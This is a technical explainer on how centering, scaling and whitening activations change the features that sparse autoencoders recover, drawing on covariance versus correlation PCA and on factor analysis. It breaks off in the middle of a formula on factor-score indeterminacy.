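# How centering and scaling language model activations change the features that sparse dictionaries recover

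## Sparse dictionaries and the operations applied before they are fitted

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions learned from a neural network's activations so that a sum of only a few of them approximates each activation. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these dictionaries to break a language model's internal state into parts that a person can examine one at a time. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Before training it, researchers generally preprocess the activations in some fixed way, by subtracting an average, dividing by a length or a standard deviation, or leaving out certain tokens. This preprocessing helps determine which directions the SAE finds, but papers tend to describe it in only a sentence or two. Statisticians encountered the same problem decades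 earlier in principal component analysis and factor analysis.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. That vector is the token's activation. In GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, it has 768 coordinates; in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B it has 8,192. Many SAEs take their activations from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), a token's residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

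$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}.$$

The first added term comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that layers pass information to one another only through the streams. The streams at a middle layer therefore together hold everything that the later layers will use.

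A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably distinguishes many more things than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and read them back. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because these directions overlap, a readout along one picks up a little of its neighbours. Rare features are seldom present together, though, and a nonlinear readout can filter out the small errors. High-dimensional spaces can hold many more features with little overlap, since the number of nearly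 perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as the case where feature directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified kind can recover each feature to within a specified tolerance.

Elhage and colleagues also describe the residual stream as having no privileged axes. In principle, one could multiply the stream by an invertible matrix and the weights that read from it by the inverse, and the model would be the same but with different coordinates. Several preprocessing steps nevertheless treat each coordinate separately.

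### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows a trained model's feature directions in advance, so researchers estimate them from activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a one-layer model with 512 neurons, learning dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions, and many later SAEs keep their design. For an activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a dictionary of $m > d$ directions, the SAE computes

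$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder of an SAE subtracts a learned bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation, takes the inner product of the result with each of $m$ encoder rows, and adds a second bias. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero coefficient $z_i$ by $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, sums the products, and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back. The reconstruction is therefore $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, and a feature is one column $d_i$ together with its coefficient $z_i$. Because $b_{\text{dec}}$ can learn something close to an average activation, an SAE has a form of centering built in.

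Training minimizes, averaged over many tokens,

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients, and it drives most of them to zero. It also reduces the coefficients that should be nonzero, so the SAE systematically underestimates them. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe this effect, called shrinkage, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

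Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active features. Their TopK SAE computes $z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients for each token and sets the others to zero, and its loss is the reconstruction error alone. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use a typical setting for GPT-2, with 64 active features per token out of 3,072.

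The decoder columns need a fixed length. Multiplying every column by ten and dividing every coefficient by ten reduces the L1 penalty to a tenth without changing the reconstruction or the set of active features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that training could lower the loss in this way without limit, and they follow Bricken and colleagues in constraining each column to length one. TopK has no such penalty, but Delisle and Tan still rescale the columns to length one after every update. Each coefficient then equals the length of the vector its feature adds to the reconstruction. However, a column of length one in the coordinates of the rescaled activations generally has a different length in the original coordinates.

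Both versions use squared distance as their error metric, the rule for how much an error counts in each direction, so an error of one unit counts the same in every direction. Reconstructing a direction along which activations vary by hundreds therefore removes far more loss than reconstructing one along which they vary by tenths. Preprocessing has most of its influence through this difference in loss.

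### Variance, and how much of it a dictionary explains

For $N$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the mean and the covariance matrix are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t x_t, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t (x_t - \mu)(x_t - \mu)^\top.$$

The $j$-th diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ is the variance of coordinate $j$, the average squared distance from its mean. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two coordinates tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

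Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the data vary most. The first principal component, PC1, is the unit vector $v_1$ for which the projections $v_1^\top(x_t - \mu)$ have the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on. These vectors are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so the share along PC1 is $w_1 = \lambda_1 / \sum_i \lambda_i$.

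The standard score for a dictionary is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu\rVert^2}.$$

It is zero for a perfect reconstruction and one for a dictionary that does no better than returning the mean every time. Delisle and Tan add a second score, content FVU, which leaves PC1 out. With $P_\perp = I - v_1 v_1^\top$, the matrix that deletes the PC1 part of a vector,

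$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert P_\perp(x - \hat{x})\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert P_\perp(x - \mu)\rVert^2}.$$

The ordinary score is a weighted average of the error on PC1 and the error on everything else:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero and content FVU is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported figure. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the content variance unexplained.

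### Massive activations

A few very large values account for such lopsided variance. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "activation" to mean a single coordinate of a single token, and counts one as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest has a magnitude of about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. Massive activations in this model occur in two fixed coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break, so there are at most four among about 40,000 values.

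These values barely depend on the text, and the model uses them much like constants. When Sun and colleagues set the four values to zero, the model's mean accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, but when they set them to their averages, it was 68.94%.

A very large activation can dominate the covariance even when it is rare. If a share $p$ of tokens has an extra value $M$ in one coordinate, that coordinate's variance rises by $p(1-p)M^2$. For one token in a thousand and $M = 2{,}500$, this is about 6,200. An ordinary coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, so four thousand of them together contribute 1,000. In the ten language models that Delisle and Tan examined, the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance at a middle layer.

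Massive activations differ from the outliers studied in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026), which are coordinates with a large, nearly constant value on every token. Those outliers lead to dead features, which never become active on any input. They shift the mean but add almost no variance, whereas massive activations are rare spikes that add a great deal of variance.

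### The operations

In the table, $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones, $m(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j$ is the average of one token's coordinates, and $s_j = \sqrt{\Sigma_{jj}}$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $j$ over the dataset.

| Operation | Result | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Centering | $x - \mu$ | dataset mean |
| One global factor | $c\,x$ | one number for the layer |
| Division by each token's norm | $x / \lVert x \rVert$ | the token itself |
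| Subtraction of each token's coordinate average | $x - m(x)\,\mathbf{1}$ | the token itself |
| Division by each coordinate's standard deviation | $x_j / s_j$ for every $j$ | $d$ dataset statistics |
| Whitening | $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$ | mean and full covariance |
| Removal of one direction | $x - (v^\top x)\,v$, with $\lVert v\rVert = 1$ | the chosen direction |
| Exclusion of tokens | $x$ unchanged, some tokens left out | a rule for choosing tokens |

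Scaling by a global factor $c$ is the mildest operation. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, sets $c$ so that the mean squared norm is one. Without this factor, a penalty tuned at one layer would not suit another, because raw norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers.

Whitening, the strongest of these operations, multiplies the activations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This matrix has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$, with eigenvalues $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so it shrinks directions of large variance and stretches those of small variance until all have variance one. Because directions with almost no variance are stretched by a very large factor, practitioners often add a small constant to the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ first.

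Subtracting a token's coordinate average $m(x)$ from each coordinate removes $m(x)\,\mathbf{1}$, the projection of $x$ onto the vector of ones. Unlike centering, this removes one fixed direction, which is the same for every model and dataset. Gao and colleagues subtract this average and then divide by the norm of what remains. *ScopeSAE* (2026) instead divides by the standard deviation over the token's coordinates in the second step. That standard deviation is the same norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so the two recipes differ only by a global factor of $\sqrt{d}$, apart from a small constant that guards against division by zero.

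Delisle and Tan remove PC1 by centering the activations, subtracting the PC1 part, and training the SAE on the rest, then adding the PC1 part back to the output. They call this procedure bypass. Excluding tokens doesn't change individual activations, but it changes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and therefore every operation that uses either.

*Gemma Scope* folds a global scaling factor into the SAE's weights after training, so the finished SAE needs no separate scaling step. Any fixed invertible map can be folded in this way, but division by each token's norm cannot, because the divisor changes from token to token.

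### Four tokens, three pipelines

Suppose four tokens have the two-dimensional activations $(10, 1)$, $(10, -1)$, $(14, 1)$ and $(14, -1)$. Their mean is $(12, 0)$. The first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

| Pipeline | The four tokens afterwards | Variance along coordinate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Centering | $(-2, 1)$, $(-2, -1)$, $(2, 1)$, $(2, -1)$ | 80% |
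| Centering, then division by each coordinate's standard deviation | $(-1, 1)$, $(-1, -1)$, $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ | 50% |
| Division by each token's norm | $(0.995, 0.100)$, $(0.995, -0.100)$, $(0.997, 0.071)$, $(0.997, -0.071)$ | 0.02% |

Centering changes the angles between tokens but not the variances. The first and last tokens point in almost the same direction before centering, with a cosine of 0.985, and in exactly opposite directions after it. Dividing by the standard deviations then gives every direction the same variance, so no single direction is PC1. Whitening would do the same here because the coordinates are uncorrelated. Dividing the original tokens by their norms instead nearly removes the difference between first coordinates of 10 and 14, which was mostly a difference in length, and PC1 becomes the second coordinate.

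The order of the two steps also matters. After centering, all four tokens have length $\sqrt{5}$, so dividing by the norm scales them all equally, and the first coordinate keeps its 80% of the variance. A dictionary with a single direction, a free bias and coefficients of either sign would minimize squared error by choosing PC1. It would therefore return the first coordinate if centering comes first and the second coordinate if division by the norm comes first.

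### What the features describe

SAEs trained on identical data from different random seeds learn partly different features, so any comparison of two preprocessing pipelines has to allow for this variation. Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if the other dictionary contains a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it, and by that measure 44% to 68% of the features in whole dictionaries are shared. But in the models where massive activations cause trouble, preprocessing by removing PC1 raised the sharing rate among the 50 features that matter most to the model's predictions from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.

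Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. As a control relevant to this question, they trained an SAE on a transformer with random weights. Its features had a higher median score on an automated interpretability test than the trained model's features, largely because many of them each responded to a single token, but human judgment favoured the trained model. Some of a dictionary's features can evidently come from the text alone.

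When two defensible pipelines give different features for the same model, the features may reflect the model's computation, the text it processed, or the units used to measure the SAE's error. A feature that appears under only one pipeline is hard to attribute to the model without a reason to prefer that pipeline's units.

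## Covariance or correlation: how units decide the principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) has two common versions. Covariance PCA centers the variables and keeps them in their own units. Correlation PCA also divides each variable by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix. The two versions can find very different components in the same data. Both minimize squared distance, as the usual sparse autoencoder does, so the arguments for each are directly relevant to preprocessing activations.

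### Why a change of units changes the components

Pearson (1901), in *On lines and planes of closest fit to systems of points*, looked for the line or plane that minimizes the sum of squared perpendicular distances to a cloud of points. In 1933 Harold Hotelling instead looked for a smaller set of independent variables that would determine the values of many observed ones. He chose combinations that successively account for as much of the total variance as possible.

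Jolliffe's textbook *Principal Component Analysis* (2nd ed., 2002) shows that the two problems have the same solution. A point's squared distance from the mean equals the squared length of its projection onto a line through the mean plus its squared distance from that line. The line that maximizes the total squared length of the projections therefore minimizes the total squared distance to the points. However, Pearson's geometry applies to the points without rescaling, whereas Hotelling worked from a correlation matrix.

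A perpendicular distance adds a squared difference in one variable to a squared difference in another, which assumes an equivalence between their units. Jolliffe illustrates this with a length in centimetres and a weight in grams, each with variance 80, and a covariance of 44. PC1 weights the two variables equally and accounts for 77.5% of the variance. If the same lengths are expressed in millimetres, their variance is 8,000 and the covariance is 440. PC1 is then 0.998 times the length plus 0.055 times the weight, and it accounts for 99.3% of the variance.

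Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, point out that there is nothing inherently wrong with adding variables in different units, since linear regression does so all the time. In a regression, going from centimetres to millimetres divides the coefficient by ten and leaves every prediction as it was. PCA cannot compensate in this way, because its coefficient vector must have length one. Covariance PCA looks for the weights $v$ that maximize $v^\top \Sigma v$ subject to $v^\top v = 1$. Suppose an analyst multiplies the variables by positive factors, the diagonal entries of a matrix $D$. A combination with weights $w$ on the new variables is the same as one with weights $v = Dw$ on the old ones, so the problem becomes

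$$\max_v \; v^\top \Sigma v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top D^{-2} v = 1.$$

Rescaling the variables leaves the objective unchanged but turns the constraint from a sphere into an ellipsoid, which is longest along the variables with the largest scaling factors. If every variable has the same factor, the constraint remains a sphere and the components keep their directions. Correlation PCA scales each variable by $1/s_j$, the reciprocal of its standard deviation.

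### Two variables, two answers

Take two variables with variances 100 and 1 and a covariance of 6. Their standard deviations are 10 and 1, so their correlation is 0.6, and the two matrices are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 6 \\ 6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are 100.36 and 0.64, so the first principal component from covariance PCA, about $(0.998, 0.060)$, explains 99.4% of the variance. The eigenvalues of $R$ are 1.6 and 0.4, so the first component from correlation PCA, $(0.707, 0.707)$, explains 80%.

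Undoing the scaling of the correlation PC1 does not recover the covariance PC1. Multiplying the entries of the correlation PC1 by the standard deviations gives $(7.07, 0.707)$, or $(0.995, 0.100)$ at length one. This is near the covariance PC1, but its slope is 0.100 instead of 0.060. Using the entries of the correlation PC1 as weights on the scaled variables gives a direction even further from the covariance PC1. The combination $0.707\,(x_1/10) + 0.707\,x_2$ has weights proportional to $(0.100, 0.995)$ on the original variables, which is almost perpendicular to the covariance PC1.

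The failure is general. Let $v$ be an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with a nonzero eigenvalue. Rescaling turns $v$ into $Dv$ if $v$ is a direction in space and into $D^{-1}v$ if it is a set of weights. Either one is an eigenvector of the rescaled matrix $D\Sigma D$ only if $D^2 v = c\,v$ for some number $c$, which requires all the variables with nonzero entries in $v$ to have the same scaling factor. Here both entries are nonzero but the factors are 0.1 and 1, so the condition fails.

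The figures of 99.4% and 80% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of a total variance of 101 and the second a share of 2. A fairer comparison is to predict each variable from PC1 by regression. The covariance PC1 accounts for practically all the variance of the first variable but only 36% of the variance of the second, while the correlation PC1 accounts for 80% of each. Jolliffe gives a general result, already in Hotelling's paper, that the first $q$ correlation components maximize the sum of these proportions over all the variables. In the example, the sum is 1.60 for the correlation PC1 and 1.36 for the covariance PC1. Because these proportions have no units, the result justifies correlation PCA without relying on the data having been standardized first. Jolliffe treats it as one more reason to prefer correlation PCA in most circumstances.

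Correlation PCA gives a PC1 of $(0.707, 0.707)$ for any two positively correlated variables, so the equal weights are not specific to these data. The strength of the correlation affects only the share of variance that PC1 explains.

The contrast between covariance and correlation PCA is more informative with more variables. Jolliffe compares the two on eight blood measurements from 72 patients in a clinical trial. The coefficients below are rounded to the nearest 0.2.

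| Measurement | Standard deviation | Covariance PC1 | Correlation PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red blood cells | 0.371 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Platelets | 41.253 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| White blood cells | 1.935 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Neutrophils | 0.077 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Lymphocytes | 0.071 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Bilirubin | 4.037 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Sodium | 2.732 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Potassium | 0.297 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Share of variance | | 98.6% | 34.9% |

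The covariance PC1 is the platelet count, whose variance is about a hundred times larger than any other. The second component is nearly the same as bilirubin, and the first six correspond to single variables in order of variance, which a table of standard deviations would also show. The correlation PC1 contrasts the first four measurements with the last four. When massive activations are present, a language model's PC1 can resemble the platelet count case, with nearly all of it coming from one or two coordinates.

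### Arbitrary units and real differences in variance

The main argument for standardizing is that units are often arbitrary. When a dataset mixes lengths, weights, temperatures and scores on a five-point scale, the result of covariance PCA depends on measurement conventions that have nothing to do with the objects. Jolliffe also asks what it would mean to add a temperature to a weight. Standardized variables have no units, so adding them avoids this problem, and components are easier to compare between studies.

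Standardizing can remove useful information, however, because differences in variance may be real. For example, one part of an animal may vary much more in size than another, and dividing by the standard deviations removes that difference. The usual case for covariance PCA is therefore a dataset in which all variables share a unit. Jolliffe notes that standardizing such data can itself be seen as choosing an arbitrary unit for each variable. Covariance PCA also makes statistical inference about the population easier, and its coefficients apply directly to the original variables.

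Sharing a unit does not by itself make covariance the right choice. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements, all in the same unit, of 88 fossil teeth from *Kuehneotherium*, an early mammal. The first two covariance components, which describe a tooth's overall size and an aspect of its shape, hold 95.5% of the variance. The first two correlation components hold 93.7%. The two versions give similar results, but the variances of the nine measurements do not differ much, so a clear disagreement was unlikely in this dataset. Jolliffe warns in his textbook that covariance PCA provides little information when the variances differ widely, even if the units are the only sensible ones.

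The coordinates of an activation also seem to share a unit, since every layer adds to the same running total. But the model's weights could in principle compensate for a different scale in each coordinate, so a shared unit is weaker evidence that scales are comparable here than it is for teeth measured with one ruler.

Standardizing also enlarges variables that are almost entirely noise. Suppose that 2 of 100 instruments register a real signal with variance 100 and the other 98 register independent noise with variance 0.01. The two useful instruments account for 99.5% of the variance before standardizing and 2% after it. With unlimited data, correlation PCA would still find the signal, because two instruments with a correlation of 0.9 produce an eigenvalue of 1.9, while the independent noise variables produce eigenvalues of 1. With only 100 samples, chance correlations among the noise variables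 produce an eigenvalue close to 4, so correlation PCA would miss the signal, while covariance PCA would still find it easily.

### Eight pretreatments of one dataset

van den Berg, Hoefsloot and colleagues (2006), in *Centering, scaling, and transformations*, tested the choice on real measurements from metabolomics, the study of the small molecules, or metabolites, in cells. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* S12 on four carbon sources and measured the contents of the cells by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. After cleaning, the data consisted of 140 variables in 13 samples. Concentrations in such data can differ 5,000-fold, and an abundant metabolite is not necessarily more important to the cell than a scarce one.

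The team applied eight pretreatments, all of which included centering, and ran PCA on each version of the data. In the table, $\bar{x}_j$ is the mean of metabolite $j$ and $s_j$ is its standard deviation. The third column shows how well the samples separated by carbon source. The last column shows whether the ranking of metabolites still depended on their average concentration or on how much they varied.

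| Pretreatment | Operation besides centering | Grouping of samples | Ranking depends on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | none | intermediate | yes |
| Autoscaling | division by $s_j$ | clear | no |
| Pareto scaling | division by $\sqrt{s_j}$ | intermediate | yes |
| Range scaling | division by maximum minus minimum | clear | no |
| Vast scaling | division by $s_j$ and by $s_j/\bar{x}_j$ | poor | somewhat |
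| Level scaling | division by $\bar{x}_j$ | clear | yes |
| Log transformation | logarithm | clear | yes |
| Power transformation | a power of each value | intermediate | yes |

Centering alone gives covariance PCA, and autoscaling gives correlation PCA. Pareto scaling lies between them. It turns a variance of $s_j^2$ into $s_j$, so large differences in variance shrink without disappearing. In the two-variable example above, the variances become 10 and 1, and PC1 becomes $(0.980, 0.198)$ with 94.4% of the variance. Like covariance PCA, PCA after Pareto scaling depends on the variables' units. If a change of units makes a variable's values 100 times larger, its Pareto-scaled values become ten times larger. In the bacterial data, Pareto scaling gave PCA results similar to those of centering alone.

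The leading metabolites changed with the pretreatment. Glucose-6-phosphate ranked first after centering, whereas glyceraldehyde-3-phosphate ranked first after range scaling. Glyceraldehyde-3-phosphate ranked 11th after autoscaling, 38th after level scaling and 71st after centering. A laboratory that followed up only the top ten candidates would have studied this compound after range scaling but not after the other three pretreatments.

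Part of this dependence comes from the ranking formula. For each metabolite, van den Berg and colleagues multiplied its squared loading on a component by the component's squared singular value, then added the results for the first three components. The total is the part of the metabolite's sum of squares that those components reproduce, so it cannot exceed that sum of squares. After centering alone, a metabolite with a small variance therefore cannot rank high, however closely it follows the carbon source. Autoscaling gives every metabolite the same variance, and so the same upper limit.

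The team concluded that autoscaling and range scaling performed best, partly because these two removed the dependence on concentration and on the amount of variation. For autoscaling, at least, much of that removal follows arithmetically from the equal ceilings, so it is weak evidence that the method finds the biologically important metabolites. The grouping of the samples is a better test because the experimenters knew the carbon sources in advance. But level scaling and the log transformation also passed this test, and the team judged the groups by eye in a single dataset.

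Van den Berg and colleagues also checked how stable the rankings were when they left out two or three samples at a time. Range scaling was the least stable because it estimates each divisor from just two values, and autoscaling was the next least stable. The other six methods were more stable, but some of them only because they give more weight to abundant metabolites, whose measurements have smaller relative errors. They stress that the most stable ranking need not be the most relevant one. Similarly, a high sharing rate between sparse dictionaries need not mean that the shared features are the most relevant.

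Their last warning is about software that lets users switch pretreatments on and off. An analyst can easily try one after another until the result agrees with expectations, a practice they call "method mining". If those expectations are wrong, the analyst will have chosen the method that best hides the error.

### Noise in the variables that vary most

Scarce metabolites have large relative errors, so dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the noise. In protein structures, the noise can instead be in the variables with large standard deviations. Theobald and Wuttke (2008), in *Accurate Structural Correlations from Maximum Likelihood Superpositions*, aligned sets of alternative structures for the same protein and studied which atoms tend to move together. They chose the correlation matrix even though all the variables are positions in space and share a unit, which is the usual argument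 for covariance PCA.

Their example is ubiquitin, a small protein whose structure comes from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). Few distance measurements constrain one end of the chain, the C-terminal tail, so its position varies widely across the set of structures. That variation dominates the covariance PC1, though much of it reflects uncertainty about where the tail is. The correlation PC1 instead picks out two amino acids packed against each other in the core, Val5 and Ile30, which move in opposite directions. Other experiments had linked these two to ubiquitin's folding and stability. The two versions of PCA differed in a similar way on an independent set of NMR structures.

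The agreement with folding experiments supports the correlation result only indirectly. Theobald and Wuttke also ran simulations in which they knew the true correlations, but these compared two ways of aligning the structures and did not test covariance PCA against correlation PCA.

Theobald and Wuttke go too far in describing the correlation components as independent of the uncertainty in atomic positions. Independent error adds to an atom's variance but not to its covariances with other atoms, so it lowers the atom's correlations. If an atom has a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 3, all its correlations with other atoms fall to half their true values. Standardizing keeps the uncertain tail from dominating, but it does not recover the tail's true motion. Theobald and Wuttke regard covariance PCA as useful for finding the largest motions when the coordinates are precise.

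Dividing by the standard deviation thus magnified the noisiest metabolites and reduced the influence of the noisiest atoms. An analyst cannot tell from the standard deviation alone which of these is happening, because it combines real variation with error. Repeated measurements can separate the two, so that the analyst can divide by the standard deviation of the error alone. Factor analysis tries to estimate from the correlations how much of each variable's variance is not shared with the other variables.

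### Why factor analysis can be free of units

Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain the correlations among test scores by a few unobserved abilities. The model writes the $d$ observed variables as

$$x = \mu + Lf + e,$$

where $f$ holds a few uncorrelated factors with variance one, $L$ is the matrix of loadings, and $e$ holds a separate error for each variable. These errors are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. They include anything peculiar to one variable as well as measurement error. The model's covariance matrix is therefore $C = LL^\top + \Psi$, with the error variances on the diagonal of $\Psi$ and zeros elsewhere.

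Multiplying the variables by the factors in $D$ gives

$$DCD = (DL)(DL)^\top + D\Psi D.$$

The second term is still diagonal, so the rescaled data follow a factor model too, with loadings $DL$ in place of $L$. For the estimates to change in the same way, the fitting method has to cooperate. Jöreskog (1978), in *Structural Analysis of Covariance and Correlation Matrices*, compares three methods. With $\Sigma$ as the observed covariance matrix, maximum likelihood minimizes

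$$F_{\text{ML}} = \operatorname{tr}(C^{-1}\Sigma) - \log\lvert C^{-1}\Sigma\rvert - d.$$

Rescaling replaces $C^{-1}\Sigma$ with $D^{-1}(C^{-1}\Sigma)D$, which has the same trace and determinant, so every candidate solution keeps its score and the best loadings $L$ become $DL$. The same holds for generalized least squares, which minimizes $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(I - \Sigma^{-1}C)^2$. Unweighted least squares, which minimizes $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma - C)^2$, does depend on the scaling, because entries involving variables with large variances count for more.

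An example with three variables shows the difference from PCA. Suppose the variables have variance one and loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor, so that their correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. If we multiply the first variable by ten, maximum likelihood factor analysis gives loadings of 8, 0.7 and 0.6, but PC1 changes from $(0.603, 0.581, 0.547)$ to $(0.997, 0.056, 0.048)$. Multiplying the first entry of the old PC1 by ten and normalizing would have given $(0.991, 0.096, 0.090)$.

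Unlike factor analysis, PCA depends on the units of the variables because it has no separate error variance for each one. When the factor model is fitted by maximum likelihood with a single error variance shared by all variables, its loadings span the same space as the leading principal components. Rescaling the variables by different amounts makes their error variances unequal, so the data no longer fit that model. The squared-error loss of a sparse autoencoder depends on units for the same reason. Factor analysis avoids this dependence but still leaves other ambiguities, including the rotation of the factors.

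Swaminathan and Algina (1978), in *Scale freeness in factor analysis*, proved that a scale-invariant criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for scale-free estimates. It isn't necessary because multiplying an invariant criterion by the total variance of the data makes its value depend on the units without changing the best solution. It isn't sufficient because the model may impose constraints that rescaling breaks. If a model requires two tests to have equal loadings, for example, doubling the scores on one test doubles its loading, and the rescaled solution violates the requirement. Scale-free estimates therefore need both a suitable criterion and a set of allowed models that still includes each model after rescaling.

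This condition matters when researchers analyse a correlation matrix as if it were a covariance matrix. *Scale invariance and the factor analysis of correlation matrices* (1978) covers this practice for maximum likelihood and generalized least squares. For an unrestricted factor model, the maximum likelihood loadings from the correlation matrix equal those from the covariance matrix divided by the variables' standard deviations, as the algebra above implies. But the usual standard error formulas do not apply, because they treat the standard deviations as known when they are estimated from the same sample. For normally distributed data with a correlation of 0.6, the large-sample standard error of a correlation is $0.64/\sqrt{N}$. The formula for a covariance between two variables of variance one gives $1.17/\sqrt{N}$, which is 82% too large.

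Standardizing the variables can change the hypothesis that a restricted model expresses. Suppose two tests have equal loadings of 5 and error variances of 11 and 39. Their total variances are 36 and 64, so standardizing divides one loading by 6 and the other by 8, giving 0.83 and 0.63. A hypothesis of equal loadings that is true of the raw scores is therefore false of the standardized ones. Jöreskog avoids this problem in models of correlations by estimating the population standard deviations as free parameters along with the rest.

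## Rotation and scale indeterminacy, and what sparsity settles

Maximum likelihood factor analysis does not depend on the units of the variables, but it still leaves the factors undetermined. In the model $x = \mu + Lf + e$, the factors enter only through the product $Lf$, and for any invertible matrix $T$,

$$Lf = (LT)(T^{-1}f).$$

Loadings $LT$ with factors $T^{-1}f$ therefore fit every observation exactly as well as $L$ with $f$. The same is true of a sparse autoencoder's decoder, with $W_{\text{dec}}z$ in place of $Lf$, except that $T^{-1}z$ will usually not be sparse. Psychologists argued for decades about whether any criterion could single out one set of factors, and the main one they proposed was sparsity.

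### Scale, rotation and factor scores

If $T$ is diagonal with positive entries, it changes only the scale of the factors. For example, doubling a column of loadings and halving the corresponding factor leaves $Lf$ unchanged. Factor analysis and SAE training fix the scale by opposite conventions, neither of which affects the direction of a column. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, gives every factor a variance of one, whether or not the factors are correlated. SAE training instead fixes the length of each decoder column and lets the coefficients vary in size.

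Rotation is harder to settle than scale. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance one, any orthogonal $T$ keeps them so and leaves the covariance matrix of the data unchanged, because $(LT)(LT)^\top = LL^\top$. If the factors and errors are also normally distributed, the whole distribution of the data is the same for every such $T$, so no amount of data can distinguish one rotation from another. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, trace this result to a 1956 paper by Anderson and Rubin. They find it odd that textbooks repeat the result and then recommend rotation anyway on the grounds that it makes factors easier to interpret in practice.

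Even complete knowledge of $L$ and of the error variances $\Psi$ does not determine the factor scores, the values of $f$ for each individual. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, gives a formula for the possible solutions. For uncorrelated factors and a model covariance $C = LL^\top + \Psi$, it is

$$f = L^\top C^{-1}(x - \mu) + Qs, \qquad QQ^\top = I - L^\top C^{-1}L.$$

The first term is the best linear prediction of the factors from the data. The second is arbitrary, since $s$ can be any random vector that is uncorrelated with $x$ and has uncorrelated entries of mean zero and variance one. With a single factor, let $\rho^2 = L^\top C^{-1}L$ be the share of the factor's variance that the data predict. Replacing $s$ with $-s$ gives a second set of scores that fits equally well, and the correlation between the two sets is

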